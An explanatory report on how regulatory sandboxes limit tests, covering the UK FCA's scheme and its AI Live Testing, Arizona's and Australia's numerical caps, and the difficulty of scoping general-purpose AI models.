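# Scope limits in regulatory sandboxes for general-purpose AI

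## What a regulatory sandbox is and what its limits are for

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited scheme in which approved firms test a product, often while the regulator relaxes some of the usual legal requirements. The idea comes from finance. In 2014 the British Chancellor of the Exchequer commissioned a report on financial technology from the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, whose recommendations included a sandbox, according to a UK government case study. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the design to clinical trials, in which a company tries a drug on a limited group of patients before it may sell to everyone. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016. By 2023, according to a count cited in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025),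 there were about 100 sandbox initiatives worldwide, and the idea had spread to fields outside finance, such as driverless cars and the practice of law.

Schemes called regulatory sandboxes differ considerably, and the OECD notes that the term has no universally accepted definition. The UK government's business guide *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) distinguishes regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities temporarily modify or disapply some requirements, from advisory sandboxes, in which they only give guidance on existing rules. Ahern lists the inability to relax rules among the reasons why AI firms may stay away from the sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. EU governments later agreed, in December 2026, on non-binding principles that allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support,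 aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

### Why regulators let firms test on real customers

When a firm develops a new product, it does not know how existing rules apply to the product, and the regulator does not know how the product will affect its users. Several works, including *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes: Activities, Requirements, and Technical Assessment* (2025), argue that live testing can provide this information in a way that consultations and pilot projects cannot easily match.

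The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the report to the Treasury that laid out the British scheme, gives the example of automated investment advice. A firm opens its advice platform to a limited number of consumers, and a human adviser reviews each of the algorithm's recommendations before any transaction goes through. The firm learns how people behave when they use the platform, which it could not have learned from old case files. It also learns how the algorithm's advice compares with a human's assessment, though old case files might have been enough for that.

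The FCA considered a safer alternative, a "virtual sandbox" in which firms would run their products on public or shared data without entering the market, so nobody outside the firm could lose money. But a firm could not use it to study people who do not know they are in a test, and people who do know may act differently. Asking for informed consent also distorts the results of live tests, because cautious customers decline and leave a skewed sample. Making a test more like ordinary commerce makes it more informative but also exposes its customers to more risk.

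Sandboxes also have a commercial motive. The FCA argued that uncertainty about the rules delays products and discourages investors, though it had to rely on figures from other industries. Research on medical technology suggested that such uncertainty lengthens the time to market by about a third, at a cost of about 8% of a product's lifetime revenue, and a report on biopharmaceuticals suggested that it lowers company valuations by about 15%. Later studies of financial sandboxes found that participating firms raise more money. Allen, a law professor and critic of the model, points out that this is evidence of a benefit to the firms, and that almost nothing is known about whether anyone else gains.

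In the earlier article *Sandbox Boundaries*, Allen argued that giving up consumer protections is a problem, but that regulators may be able to justify it if the test teaches them enough to protect consumers better afterwards. On that view, customers in a test risk harm to produce knowledge that others will use, and the limits on the test determine how much those customers can lose.

### Four kinds of relief

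Regulatory sandboxes offer four levels of relief from the rules, which differ mainly in who can still act against the firm when a test goes wrong.

Advice is the weakest form of relief. The regulator tells the firm how it interprets the existing rules as they apply to the test, and every rule stays in force. Still, a firm that follows the FCA's version, individual guidance, can be certain that the FCA will not take action against it. An advisory sandbox offers no other kind of relief.

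A no-action letter is a regulator's statement that it does not intend to enforce a rule against a described product. The rule does not change, so the letter restrains only the regulator that sent it. In its 2015 plan, the FCA proposed to issue such letters where it was reasonably satisfied that a test would not breach its requirements or harm its objectives. The assurance would last until the firm finished the test or the FCA closed it. The FCA stressed that a letter would not limit a firm's liability to its customers, but acknowledged in an appendix to the same report that claims for breach of statutory duty "might be hampered".

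Under a waiver or modification, a named rule does not apply, or applies in changed form, to a named firm for a set time, so conduct that would have been a breach becomes lawful. British statute let the FCA grant one only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or fail to achieve the rule's purpose, and the waiver would not adversely affect the FCA's own objectives. Waivers also reduce customers' protection, because the UK compensation scheme for customers of failed financial firms then covers them only if the firm breached the general law, for instance through negligence or misrepresentation. A class waiver is open to any firm that meets stated conditions, so the regulator may never look closely at the particular firm that uses it.

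A regulator can usually waive only its own rules, and only as far as statute permits. The strongest relief is a statutory power to disapply legislation, which lets the government suspend parts of the statute itself for firms in a sandbox. In July 2026 the UK government said it would seek such powers for the whole economy, along with a means of making the changes permanent if testing went well. In 2015 the FCA examined a narrower version, an exemption from authorisation (the licence that financial firms need) for any firm in the sandbox. It judged this unfeasible because EU law, which then bound the UK, required many of those firms to hold a licence. It was also concerned that customers would have no cover from the compensation scheme and in most cases no access to the financial ombudsman, that its regular powers would not apply, and that some firms might take advantage of the exemption while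 conducting unauthorised business.

Restricted authorisation, which the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists beside waivers, guidance and no-action letters, does not fit neatly on this scale because it is both a relief and a limit. It is a licence that lets a new firm test its idea and do nothing else. The firm has to meet only requirements proportionate to the test, and it applies to have the restrictions lifted when it is ready to trade fully.

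### The limits on a test

A scope limit is any boundary on a sandbox test. The more law the authorities set aside, the more the customers depend on these boundaries. The main ones, with the harm that each should contain, are these:

- Eligibility criteria keep out firms that are unprepared, or that want lighter rules and have nothing new to test.
- A product limit specifies what the firm may offer, and so contains harm from activities that the regulator never examined.
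- A limit on the rules relaxed confines the relief to requirements that obstruct the test, so that customers do not lose other protections for no purpose.
- A scale cap, which is a limit stated as a number of customers, a number of transactions or a sum of money, keeps the total loss small if the product fails.
- A time limit bounds how long customers are exposed, and keeps a temporary exemption from becoming permanent through neglect.
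- A red line is a rule or right that the sandbox law places beyond any relaxation, and it excludes harms that no amount of learning would justify, such as serious physical injury.
- Redress is a customer's route to compensation or correction after harm, and it moves the loss from the customer back to the firm.
- A power to stop lets the regulator suspend or end a test, which contains harm that nobody foresaw at the time of approval.

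Knight and Mitchell's *The Sandbox Paradox* describes the common pattern in finance as a temporary test on a limited number of consumers, with provisions for protecting and compensating them and a duty to share information with the regulator. Regulators differ more in how they set the limits. A legislature can write the same numerical limit into law for every firm, but the FCA instead negotiated safeguards for each test. Its early safeguards included extra capital, attempts to break into a firm's systems to find weaknesses, and review of automated advice by an adviser.

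Tighter limits are not always better, as the FCA's discussion of redress shows. The most protective option it considered would have required every firm to promise to repay all losses, including investment losses, and prove that it had the money to do so. The FCA preferred to agree compensation case by case. Requiring full repayment would have limited the sandbox to large firms, and customers who know they can't lose money may take risks they would otherwise avoid, which distorts the results. Scale caps can also make tests less informative, because a test on a few hundred people may never reveal a fault that affects one customer in ten thousand.

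### The ceiling on direct loss

Scale caps appeal to regulators because of a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose that a firm tests a payment app on 1,000 customers, and that no customer may pay in more than £500 over the whole test. (These numbers, like all those in this example, are invented.) The most that the customers can lose directly is then

1,000 × £500 = £500,000.

If N is the number of customers and m is the most that each can lose, the direct loss L satisfies L ≤ N × m. This ceiling holds whether the money is lost to fraud, a software fault or the firm's collapse, so the regulator does not have to estimate how likely any of these is. That is very useful for a new product, because nobody yet knows its failure rate.

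The other limits also affect the ceiling on losses. If a cap of £50 per payment replaces the £500 total, there is no ceiling until something else limits the number of payments. If each customer may make ten payments a month for six months, then m is £3,000 and the ceiling rises to £3 million. If the regulator uses its power to stop the test after two months, customers can have lost at most £1 million. Redress determines who bears the loss. In the worst case of the original example, a firm that sets aside £500,000 can repay everyone in full, while a firm with only £200,000 can repay 40 pence in the pound.

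All of this holds only if m is a true maximum. It is for a prepaid balance, which cannot fall below zero. But a borrower who falls behind on a loan may owe fees and interest well beyond the sum borrowed. Someone who follows bad investment advice can lose whatever they invest, possibly in accounts that the test does not cover, so a cap on the number of customers does not limit the total amount lost. That is presumably why the safeguard in the FCA's example was a human check on each recommendation.

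### Spillover

The £500,000 ceiling covers only direct losses to customers in the test. It excludes spillover, which is harm that falls outside the people, activity or period the test was meant to cover. For example, a landlord who never signed up for the payment app can miss rent that the app failed to send. A firm might use its place in the sandbox to sell something else that the regulator has not examined, and a loan from a six-month test might take five years to repay.

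Knight and Mitchell warn that a sandbox may also be unfair to competitors outside it, who do not get the participants' lighter rules. Allen raises a related worry, citing a study of British sandbox firms by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The economists found that participants raised more capital, but could not rule out that investors treated admission as a "stamp of approval". If so, customers may do the same, even after the test ends. Allen also cites research by the law professor Doug Sarro on Canadian securities regulators' sandboxes for crypto firms, which suggests that the effects on consumer welfare and financial stability can be profound once a product is on general sale.

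### When the product is a general-purpose model

Payment apps and loans have few uses, and a regulator can list most of them in advance. General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, including ones their providers did not plan for, and firms can build them into many products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are an example.

The model is the trained system that turns an input into an output, and it is one part of the product the customer uses. The product also includes the firm's instructions to the model, an interface, terms of service and perhaps a connection to the firm's records. Three companies can use the same model at the same time for a bank's debt helpline, a tenant's legal assistant and a homework tutor.

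A scope limit can apply to the product or to the model. A limit on the product might let the bank offer its helpline to 1,000 customers for six months, for questions about debt. A limit on the model might require its provider to supply one fixed version, to supply it only to approved firms, or to supply it without the ability to make payments. Limiting the helpline doesn't affect the tenant's assistant or the tutor, whereas limiting the model affects all three, including the two that the financial regulator may have no authority over. The official descriptions focus more on the product. Under the AI Act's definition, quoted in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), firms test an "innovative AI system" under an agreed plan, and the UK government's proposed AI Growth Lab is for "AI-enabled products and services".

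A cap on the helpline's customers limits how many there are, but it may no longer do much to limit what each of them can lose, since a person who came about a debt can ask about medication and get an answer. So we need to learn from the sandboxes that regulators have run, and from the broader ones that governments now propose, which limits contained harm and which depend on the product doing only one thing.

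## The UK financial regulator's sandbox, 2016 to 2026

The Financial Conduct Authority took its first sandbox applications in June 2016. The scheme has no standard cap on customers or money. A firm proposes a test, an FCA case officer helps to design it, and the two sides agree how many people it may reach and what will protect them. The UK government now uses figures from the scheme to argue for a sandbox across the whole economy, although most of those figures describe outcomes for the firms.

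### Entry

Applicants must meet five criteria. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* gives signs that count for and against a proposal under each of them:

- In scope: the firm intends the product for the UK market, and the activity is one that the FCA regulates or that FCA-regulated firms might use.
- Genuine innovation: the product is new or significantly different. It counts against a firm if a quick search turns up many similar products.
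- Consumer benefit: customers should get a better deal, for instance through lower prices or better security, and the firm should have thought about the risks to them. A product that helps people get round regulatory or tax obligations does badly here.
- Readiness: the firm has a testing plan with clear objectives and success criteria, the resources to carry it out, enough safeguards, and the means to provide appropriate redress.
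- Need for support: the firm cannot get its answer without a live test or has no other way of engaging with the FCA, or full authorisation would cost too much for a short trial.

Being unable to compensate customers therefore counts against a firm before it has any customers. The criteria set no minimum sum, however, and the appropriate redress depends on the test.

The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes a two-stage application process. The sandbox team screens each application within two to three weeks, and a panel of senior decision-makers then takes another 8 to 12 weeks to review those that pass. Rejected firms cannot appeal.

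The FCA's *Theme 4* (2026), a page of annual metrics, shows that the most common reasons for refusal in the year to March 2026 were that firms did not need support (59%) or were not genuinely innovative (58%). Many applications evidently failed on both. The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, a review published in April 2026, lists business models that the regulator often turns away, including buy-now-pay-later credit, peer-to-peer lending, conventional payment services and money transfer. Several firms had tested new forms of money transfer in the sandbox's first year. Once a product has become ordinary, the FCA sends firms to the normal licensing route, so the sandbox does not become a permanently easier route for a whole industry.

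The FCA released application figures for the whole decade in reply to a freedom-of-information request (reference FOI2026/00771). The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 (July 2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Cohort 2 (January 2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Cohort 3 (June 2017) | 61 | 18 | 30% |
| Cohort 4 (July 2018) | 69 | 29 | 42% |
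| Cohort 5 (April 2019) | 99 | 29 | 29% |
| Cohort 6 (July 2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Cohort 7 (June 2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| After cohort 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The table leaves out January to March 2024, which the FCA reported only as part of an overlapping year. The counts are also approximate. The FCA calculated some of them by subtracting one published total from another, and some applications may still have been awaiting a decision when it extracted the data. In its 2017 report, the FCA gave 50 accepted firms for the first two cohorts, while the table shows 55.

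The FCA accepted 172 of 629 applications (27%) up to the end of 2023, and the total accepted has since risen to a little over 200. Applications nearly tripled in the latest year, but the FCA accepted about as many firms as the year before. Crypto firms probably contributed to the rise, since they could apply for licences under a new regime from September 2026. The small intake is itself an important limit, because staff write each firm's conditions by hand. Every accepted firm also gets a dedicated case officer, which would be hard to provide for thousands of participants.

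### A licence with a ceiling

Most start-ups entering the sandbox are not yet authorised, so the FCA gives them restricted authorisation, the sandbox tool it used most in the first year. The restrictions hold each firm to the volumes in its testing plan, according to the FCA's 2017 lessons-learned report. This gives the scale cap legal force, because a start-up that signed up twice the agreed number of customers would be acting outside its authorisation.

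A fully authorised bank has no such ceiling in its licence, and large authorised firms have also tested in the sandbox. The FCA can still agree a test size with a bank, but it presumably has to enforce that limit through the agreement and its ordinary powers over the bank.

Waivers seem to play a smaller part, though the FCA did not report how many firms received one in the first year. The FCA can waive its own rules but not an Act of Parliament. A firm in the sandbox must still meet the conditions for authorisation, such as competence and financial viability.

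Those conditions kept some products out altogether. Several firms wanted to underwrite insurance during their tests, which would have meant becoming authorised insurers, and they often could not meet the initial requirements. They could instead become intermediaries and let an established insurer carry the risk. Firms that wanted to run a multilateral trading facility, a type of trading venue for financial instruments, had the same trouble, because these venues need substantial capital and thoroughly stress-tested systems from the first day. In both cases the requirements were not reduced for small tests. This frustrated the firms, but it kept customers from having to rely solely on an untried start-up to pay their insurance claims.

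### Safeguards agreed test by test

The FCA applies a standard set of safeguards to every test and adds others to suit the product. These additions varied considerably in the early cases.

Several firms tested money transfers that converted the sender's currency into a digital currency and then into the recipient's currency. One of them sent sterling to South Africa. Every transfer arrived within an hour, the fastest in about two minutes, and the exchange rate was between 5% and 50% better than the best alternative. Because the money could be lost on the way, the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund in many of these tests. The agreed test volume kept the guarantee affordable for the firm.

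Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or else provide an interest-free loan of 95% of its market value. A cap on customer numbers does little here, because each customer has so much at stake. If 20 people joined such a test with homes worth £300,000 each (these numbers are invented), the firm's promises would come to

20 × £300,000 × 95% = £5.7 million.

The FCA required the firm to hold capital beyond the regulatory minimum, enough to cover its outstanding commitments on homes it failed to sell in time.

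For automated financial advice, the usual safeguard was a qualified adviser who checked the algorithm's output. In one test, an experienced adviser sat with the customer and could correct a recommendation before the customer received it, and the firm could then amend the algorithm. In another, the customer received the automated report at once, with an instruction not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. The second arrangement tested the full automated process better, but it protected customers only if they followed the instruction. Both arrangements also needed a person competent to judge every output, which is feasible when every output is a piece of financial advice and the test is small.

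### Exit

Firms normally test for about six months and must send the FCA a final report within three months of finishing. Most early holders of restricted authorisation later obtained full authorisation, so for them the time limit was mainly a review point before they entered the open market.

Every firm also needs an exit plan so that it can close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. In the first year, one firm used its plan because too few customers had signed up. This is some evidence that a firm can wind down a test in an orderly way, but weak evidence about what would happen if a firm ran out of money or its product were doing damage, when an orderly exit is harder and matters more.

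Of the 50 firms the FCA counted in the first two cohorts, nine could not test, some because they failed to secure the partners they needed. Three-quarters of the first cohort completed their tests. Around 90% of those were still planning a wider launch, and about a third of the firms that tested had significantly changed their business model along the way. These results are encouraging, but the FCA chose the firms partly for their readiness and did not compare them with similar firms outside the sandbox.

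### What small tests could not settle

In 2017 the FCA reported several problems with the sandbox. Banks refused accounts to several firms, particularly those that used distributed ledgers (the shared-record technology behind cryptocurrencies) or wanted to become payment or electronic-money institutions, and some of these firms could not run the tests they had planned. Small firms without a customer base struggled to recruit customers for their tests. One firm that wanted to show people all their financial products in one place could not finish connecting its software to other institutions' systems before the testing period ended.

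Some questions also need more time or more customers than a sandbox test allows. Savings apps were a popular subject, and in one test a large firm and a small technology company found that users saved at a significantly higher rate than a comparable control group. But the FCA could offer only "indications" about long-run effects, such as whether the habit lasts until retirement. It also thought it too early to draw robust conclusions about competition, partly because the scheme was so small. The firms testing digital-currency transfers found that volatile prices, transaction fees and the difficulty of finding enough currency to buy and sell constrained their tests. The FCA warned that they would need to manage these risks carefully if they offered the service more widely.

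*Innovation Insights* suggests that the regulator has come to think individually designed tests limit what it can learn. The FCA wants to use more cohorts that test similar products side by side, starting with stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value), because this produces comparable evidence about a policy. It also wants to be clearer about what it expects from a test.

### Funding, speed and the missing data on harm

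The FCA reported that at least 40% of the firms that completed testing in the first cohort received investment during or after their tests. By itself, this is weak evidence that the sandbox helped, since promising young firms raise money anyway. Allen cites much stronger evidence from a study of British sandbox firms by Giulio Cornelli of the Bank for International Settlements and co-authors. Because firms entered the sandbox in staggered cohorts, the economists could separate the effect of admission from the general growth of financial technology. They found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entry and that their probability of raising capital rose by about 50%. Entrants were also more likely to survive.

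The evidence on speed is weaker. In their feedback and final reports, firms told the FCA that working with a case officer had helped them reach the market sooner and saved them money on outside consultants. The FCA gave no figure for the time saved, and the firms needed the goodwill of the regulator they were describing.

None of these results answers Allen's objection, because none concerns the customers. The FCA stated in 2017 that every test had adhered to its standard safeguards, but its report contains no count of complaints, refunds or customer losses. Its annual metrics cover only applications, acceptances, sectors, technologies and reasons for refusal. These publications do not show whether the sandbox's limits contained harm or whether there was little harm to contain.

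### How the FCA now admits AI

AI firms can use the ordinary sandbox. In 2025, 31% of applications to the sandbox and to Innovation Pathways, the FCA's advice service for innovative firms, involved AI. One participant, Bourn AI, used generative AI, other machine learning and customers' banking data to assess credit for small businesses, and lent against their unpaid invoices. Another, Count Finance, tested an app that gives fully automated financial advice. Both products had a single defined purpose, which is what the sandbox was built for, even where the underlying technology could have done other things.

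The FCA has also opened two schemes specifically for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox offers computing power, synthetic data and software to firms that are still experimenting. Like the virtual sandbox the FCA considered in 2015, it involves no real customers. The scheme received 132 applications for its first cohort and supported 23 firms. The 2026 cohort has 19 participants, including the pension provider Scottish Widows and the debt charity Money Advice Trust. The FCA warns on its *Supercharged Sandbox* page that participation does not mean it has approved or endorsed a product, which addresses the worry that investors and customers will treat admission as a sign of quality.

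AI Live Testing is for products that are ready for real customers. The FCA (2025) announced a first group of seven firms, including the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, with uses such as debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling. The FCA (2026) then named a second group of eight firms, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-reference company Experian. Scottish Widows is in both groups. The second group began testing in April 2026, and its uses include credit-score insights for consumers, checks for money laundering, and "agentic payments", in which AI software can act for the customer. Testing is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

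Entering the scheme does not in itself suspend any rule. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) repeated a commitment to rely on existing frameworks and avoid extra regulation for AI. It said participants might receive individual guidance, waivers or modifications, as in the ordinary sandbox. Neither cohort announcement mentions a waiver, however, and both describe the benefit as regulatory support plus technical support from Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. In practice the scheme looks close to an advisory sandbox.

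AI Live Testing has different limits from the ordinary sandbox. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, the regulator expects participants to already hold any permissions they need. They therefore have no restricted licence, and the legal ceiling on test volumes that applies to sandbox start-ups does not apply to them. The terms also set no standard cap on customers or money, but they tie participation to one particular use of AI. If that use materially changes, the firm must discuss it with the FCA and may lose its place. The FCA can also suspend or end any firm's participation at any time. Firms must agree safeguards for the live period, including a way of dealing with harm. The details depend on the use, and the FCA has not announced the size of any test.

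The FCA deliberately chose the use as the unit of control. In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, writes that the FCA is often asked whether it tests foundation models (large general-purpose models that firms adapt to their own products). Towers explains that it tests the AI system, which includes the model, the setting in which the firm uses it, human oversight, evaluation methods, and controls on the model's inputs and outputs. In Towers's view, the risks and benefits make sense only in the context of a specific use.

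This approach has considerable advantages. The same model poses very different risks when it summarises complaints for bank staff and when it advises customers on their pensions, and the FCA has authority over the bank in both cases. The approach also makes clear that the firm deploying the system is responsible for it.

But this requires that firm to know what it has deployed. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) collects comments from 67 respondents, most of them from outside the regulated industry. Some pointed out that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose how a model works, its known biases or its margins of error. Respondents also noted that suppliers continuously update large models without the user seeing the change. A bank could then keep its use as agreed while the underlying model changed, and the terms of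 reference leave open whether that counts as a material change. A few added that firms tend to evaluate models individually and then chain them together in live use, where the interactions can go wrong.

For now the FCA is handling this through guidance that helps firms apply existing rules and creates no new ones. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), some of them drawn from AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reported the warning in its title for the insurance trade press. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the guidance also covers vulnerable customers, governance and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers.

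Products that no regulated firm deploys are harder to deal with. A person can ask a general-purpose chatbot whether to move their pension, and the chatbot's provider may have no licence from the FCA and no relationship with it. The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to examine AI in retail finance, considered this problem. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, such a service may shape what consumers understand, or recommend a course of action, while remaining outside the traditional financial relationship. The FCA will review its perimeter, the boundary between activities that need its permission and those that do not, within three to six months of the report, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). In November 2026 the FCA also published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets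 out its expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Technology providers can apply to AI Live Testing if their models are material to financial services, but none of the 15 places has gone to a leading developer of general-purpose models such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

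## Numerical caps in the Arizona and Australian fintech sandboxes

Unlike the FCA, Arizona and Australia wrote numerical limits into law and applied them to every participant. Australia's financial conduct regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), did so first, in December 2016. Arizona followed in 2018, when it became the first US state to create a sandbox. In 2020 the Australian government replaced ASIC's rules with a statutory version, the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox.

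The table compares the main limits. Arizona's limits are in US dollars and come from the Arizona Legislature's *41-5605. Scope*. The Australian limits come from the exemption ASIC (2016) issued and from its current guidance, *INFO 248 Enhanced regulatory sandbox*.

| Limit | Arizona, standard | Arizona, better-capitalised firms | Australia, 2016 | Australia, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customers | 10,000 | 17,500 | 100 | No limit |
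| Money per customer | Transfers: $2,500 each, $25,000 in total | Transfers: $15,000 each, $50,000 in total | A$10,000 per product | A$10,000 in total, for certain products |
| Loans | $15,000 each, $50,000 per borrower | Same | Up to A$25,000 per contract | A$2,000 to A$25,000 per contract |
| Total exposure | No cap | No cap | A$5 million, loans excluded | A$5 million, loans included |
| Duration | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months | 24 months |
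| Insurance or compensation | No requirement in this section | Same | Adequate insurance or an equivalent | Insurance of at least A$1 million, or an alternative that ASIC approves |

### Arizona's caps

A firm in Arizona's sandbox can offer a financial product without the state licence it would otherwise need. The state attorney general admits firms and enforces the state rules that still apply to them. Federal requirements also continue to apply (Urbina, *Arizona Fintech Sandbox Begins Accepting Applications*). To get the higher limits, a firm must show adequate capital, risk management and management oversight. The provision gives no figure for adequate capital, so the attorney general has to judge whether a firm has enough.

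The limits on money depend on the type of business. Money-transfer firms have a limit on each transfer and on each customer's total. Investment managers are subject only to the cap on customer numbers and rules against dishonest practices, so a single client could invest any amount.

Suppose that a money-transfer app has the standard limits. If it lost every dollar that the law lets its customers send, they would lose

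10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million.

A loss this large is very unlikely, because each customer would have to send ten transfers of $2,500 and lose them all. A more plausible disaster is that the app collapses overnight while handling one maximum transfer for each customer, losing 10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million. For a firm with the higher limits, the largest possible loss is $875 million and the overnight loss is $262.5 million. The overnight loss is more than ten times as large because the firm may have 75% more customers and each may send six times as much at once.

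Customers have some other protections. Applicants must explain how they will protect customers if the test fails, according to the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Arizona's fintech sandbox*. Participants must also tell customers that they are in the sandbox and disclose if they have no state licence. The state's Consumer Fraud Act still applies, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Arizona Becomes First State to Establish FinTech Sandbox*. These rules may help a customer bring a claim, but they do not ensure that the firm can pay it.

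### Australia's class waiver

ASIC's 2016 exemption was a class waiver, so an unlicensed firm did not have to apply for it. Instead, the firm sent ASIC a notice describing its service, complaints procedure and compensation arrangements, along with criminal-record and bankruptcy checks on the people in charge. The exemption began 14 days later and lasted 12 months, and a firm could use it only once. ASIC could withdraw it by writing to the firm.

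In its review of the scheme, ASIC (2017) called this a "whitelist approach" and explained that it did not examine each product or negotiate individual terms. The limits therefore had to take the place of the case officers used in Britain. In its explanatory statement, ASIC (2016) said it capped retail clients at 100 because the exemption was for testing whether an idea was viable, not for running a substantial business without a licence.

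The product limit probably mattered as much as the caps. Firms could advise on and deal in a short list of products, such as listed shares, simple investment funds and home contents insurance, but they could not issue them, so if a start-up failed, its customers would still hold their shares. Consumer groups still protested, according to Insurance News' *Fintech licence exemption alarms consumer advocates*.

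Retail clients could together lose more than 100 × A$10,000 = A$1 million, because the A$10,000 limit applied to each product and a client might buy several. Only the A$5 million limit on the total value of products capped their losses.

The 2020 version of the Australian sandbox removed the cap on retail clients and doubled the testing period. It also let firms test more products, including life insurance, superannuation (Australia's workplace pensions) and payment facilities they issue themselves. But firms now have to explain why their service is new or improved, and why its benefit to the public will outweigh any detriment.

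Firms still "notify" ASIC and all receive the same standard relief, but ASIC now has 30 days to decide whether each one has passed these tests. If it does not respond, the exemption starts on the 31st day, so a backlog at ASIC would mean that some firms entered the sandbox without being assessed.

### What the A$5 million limit covers

The 2020 cap applies to all of a firm's clients, its related companies and any earlier use of the sandbox, so a firm cannot get a fresh allowance by setting up a subsidiary. Suppose that a payment app holds its customers' balances. If 500 customers each put in the maximum of A$10,000, they have committed

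500 × A$10,000 = A$5 million,

and the app can take no more. It could equally serve 5,000 customers with A$1,000 each. Either way the most they can lose directly is A$5 million, one-fiftieth of the Arizona figure before allowing for the exchange rate. The number of customers no longer matters to the total.

Compulsory insurance covers only part of this. A firm with the minimum policy of A$1 million and no other assets could repay 20 cents in the dollar if it lost all its customers' money. The compensation arrangements also cover only losses the firm causes by breaking the law or the sandbox conditions. A customer whose shares simply fall in value gets no compensation, just as with a licensed firm.

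The A$5 million cap applies to the money that clients commit, which can be much less than what they stand to lose. For insurance, ASIC counts premiums. Suppose 10,000 hypothetical customers each paid A$500 for a policy worth A$50,000. Their premiums would just reach the cap, but their cover would total A$500 million. An authorised insurer must back each retail policy, so the cover would survive the start-up's collapse. But a customer whom the app steered to the wrong policy could have an uninsured loss 100 times the premium.

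A credit contract can run for four years, but the sandbox's complaints and compensation conditions continue for only 12 months after the exemption ends. Someone who borrows in the last month of a test could therefore have about three years of repayments left when those protections expire, unless the lender has become licensed by then.

Firms have to monitor their own compliance with the caps. A firm that exceeds a cap automatically loses its exemption and would need a licence to continue. This severe penalty works only if somebody notices the breach. ASIC told the government in 2017 that it would not monitor or supervise sandbox firms because it lacked the capacity to do so for unlicensed businesses.

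### Who used the sandboxes, and what happened

Four firms used the Australian exemption in its first year. One tested advice and dealing in listed shares, two tested services for deposit products, and one tested credit assistance. More than a dozen others contacted ASIC about it. Some firms that contacted ASIC learned that they did not need a licence, for instance because they lent only to small businesses.

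The record of the 2020 version comes mainly from the Australian Treasury's *Independent Review of the Enhanced Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), led by Maha El Dimachki. ASIC received 103 applications, mostly from payment businesses, and accepted 19 (18%). It rejected 48 because the information was incomplete, 22 because the firm had not managed its risks adequately, and 14 because the firm was ineligible.

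Of the 16 firms that had left the sandbox by the time of the review, 12 appeared to have closed. Only one had obtained a financial services licence. Most of the other survivors became authorised representatives, operating under another company's licence. El Dimachki contrasts this with the investment that British sandbox firms attracted, but investment does not measure survival. A closure may even be a good result if the test showed that nobody wanted the product. ASIC does not track what happens to participants, so it cannot say which firms closed for that reason.

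Nobody seems to have published how many firms reached a cap, how many customers complained, or whether ASIC has ever ordered a firm to put things right. In its guidance, ASIC asks each firm for a short report after the test, including the number of complaints, but firms do not have to provide one. When ASIC asked participants for progress reports, it received none.

There is even less evidence from Arizona, which seems to have no public count of its sandbox participants, their customers or any complaints, and no evaluation comparable to the Australian one. The state's caps are therefore useful as an example of legal design, but not as evidence of how such caps work in practice.

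Even a complete Australian record would leave a lot of uncertainty about the risk of serious harm to customers. If each of the 19 firms had the same independent chance p of seriously harming a customer, the probability that none did would be (1 − p)¹⁹, which is still about 5% when p is one in seven. A clean record would therefore be consistent with a scheme in which quite a large share of firms eventually caused serious harm. With so few firms, the limits on exposure calculated from the caps give customers more assurance than the record does.

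### Do the caps deter useful tests?

Several industry bodies blame the caps for low participation. The Law Council of Australia told the review that the A$5 million and A$10,000 limits were "too restrictive to attract meaningful participation from a broad range of innovative firms". The Digital Economy Council of Australia called the scheme a "bridge to nowhere", citing the caps and the lack of a route to a licence. Some firms that decided against applying also said the limits left too little room to grow.

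The case against Australia's A$5 million cap is reasonable for payment firms. If every top-up counts towards the total, an app whose 1,000 customers each add A$500 a month will reach the cap in ten months, although it is allowed to test for 24. The test would then end before the firm had learned whether customers stay.

For insurance tests, the relevant limit is probably the A$5 million total, because insurance is not on ASIC's list of products to which the A$10,000 limit per client applies. However, an industry submission reported by Insurance News complained that the per-client limit was "materially constraining" these tests.

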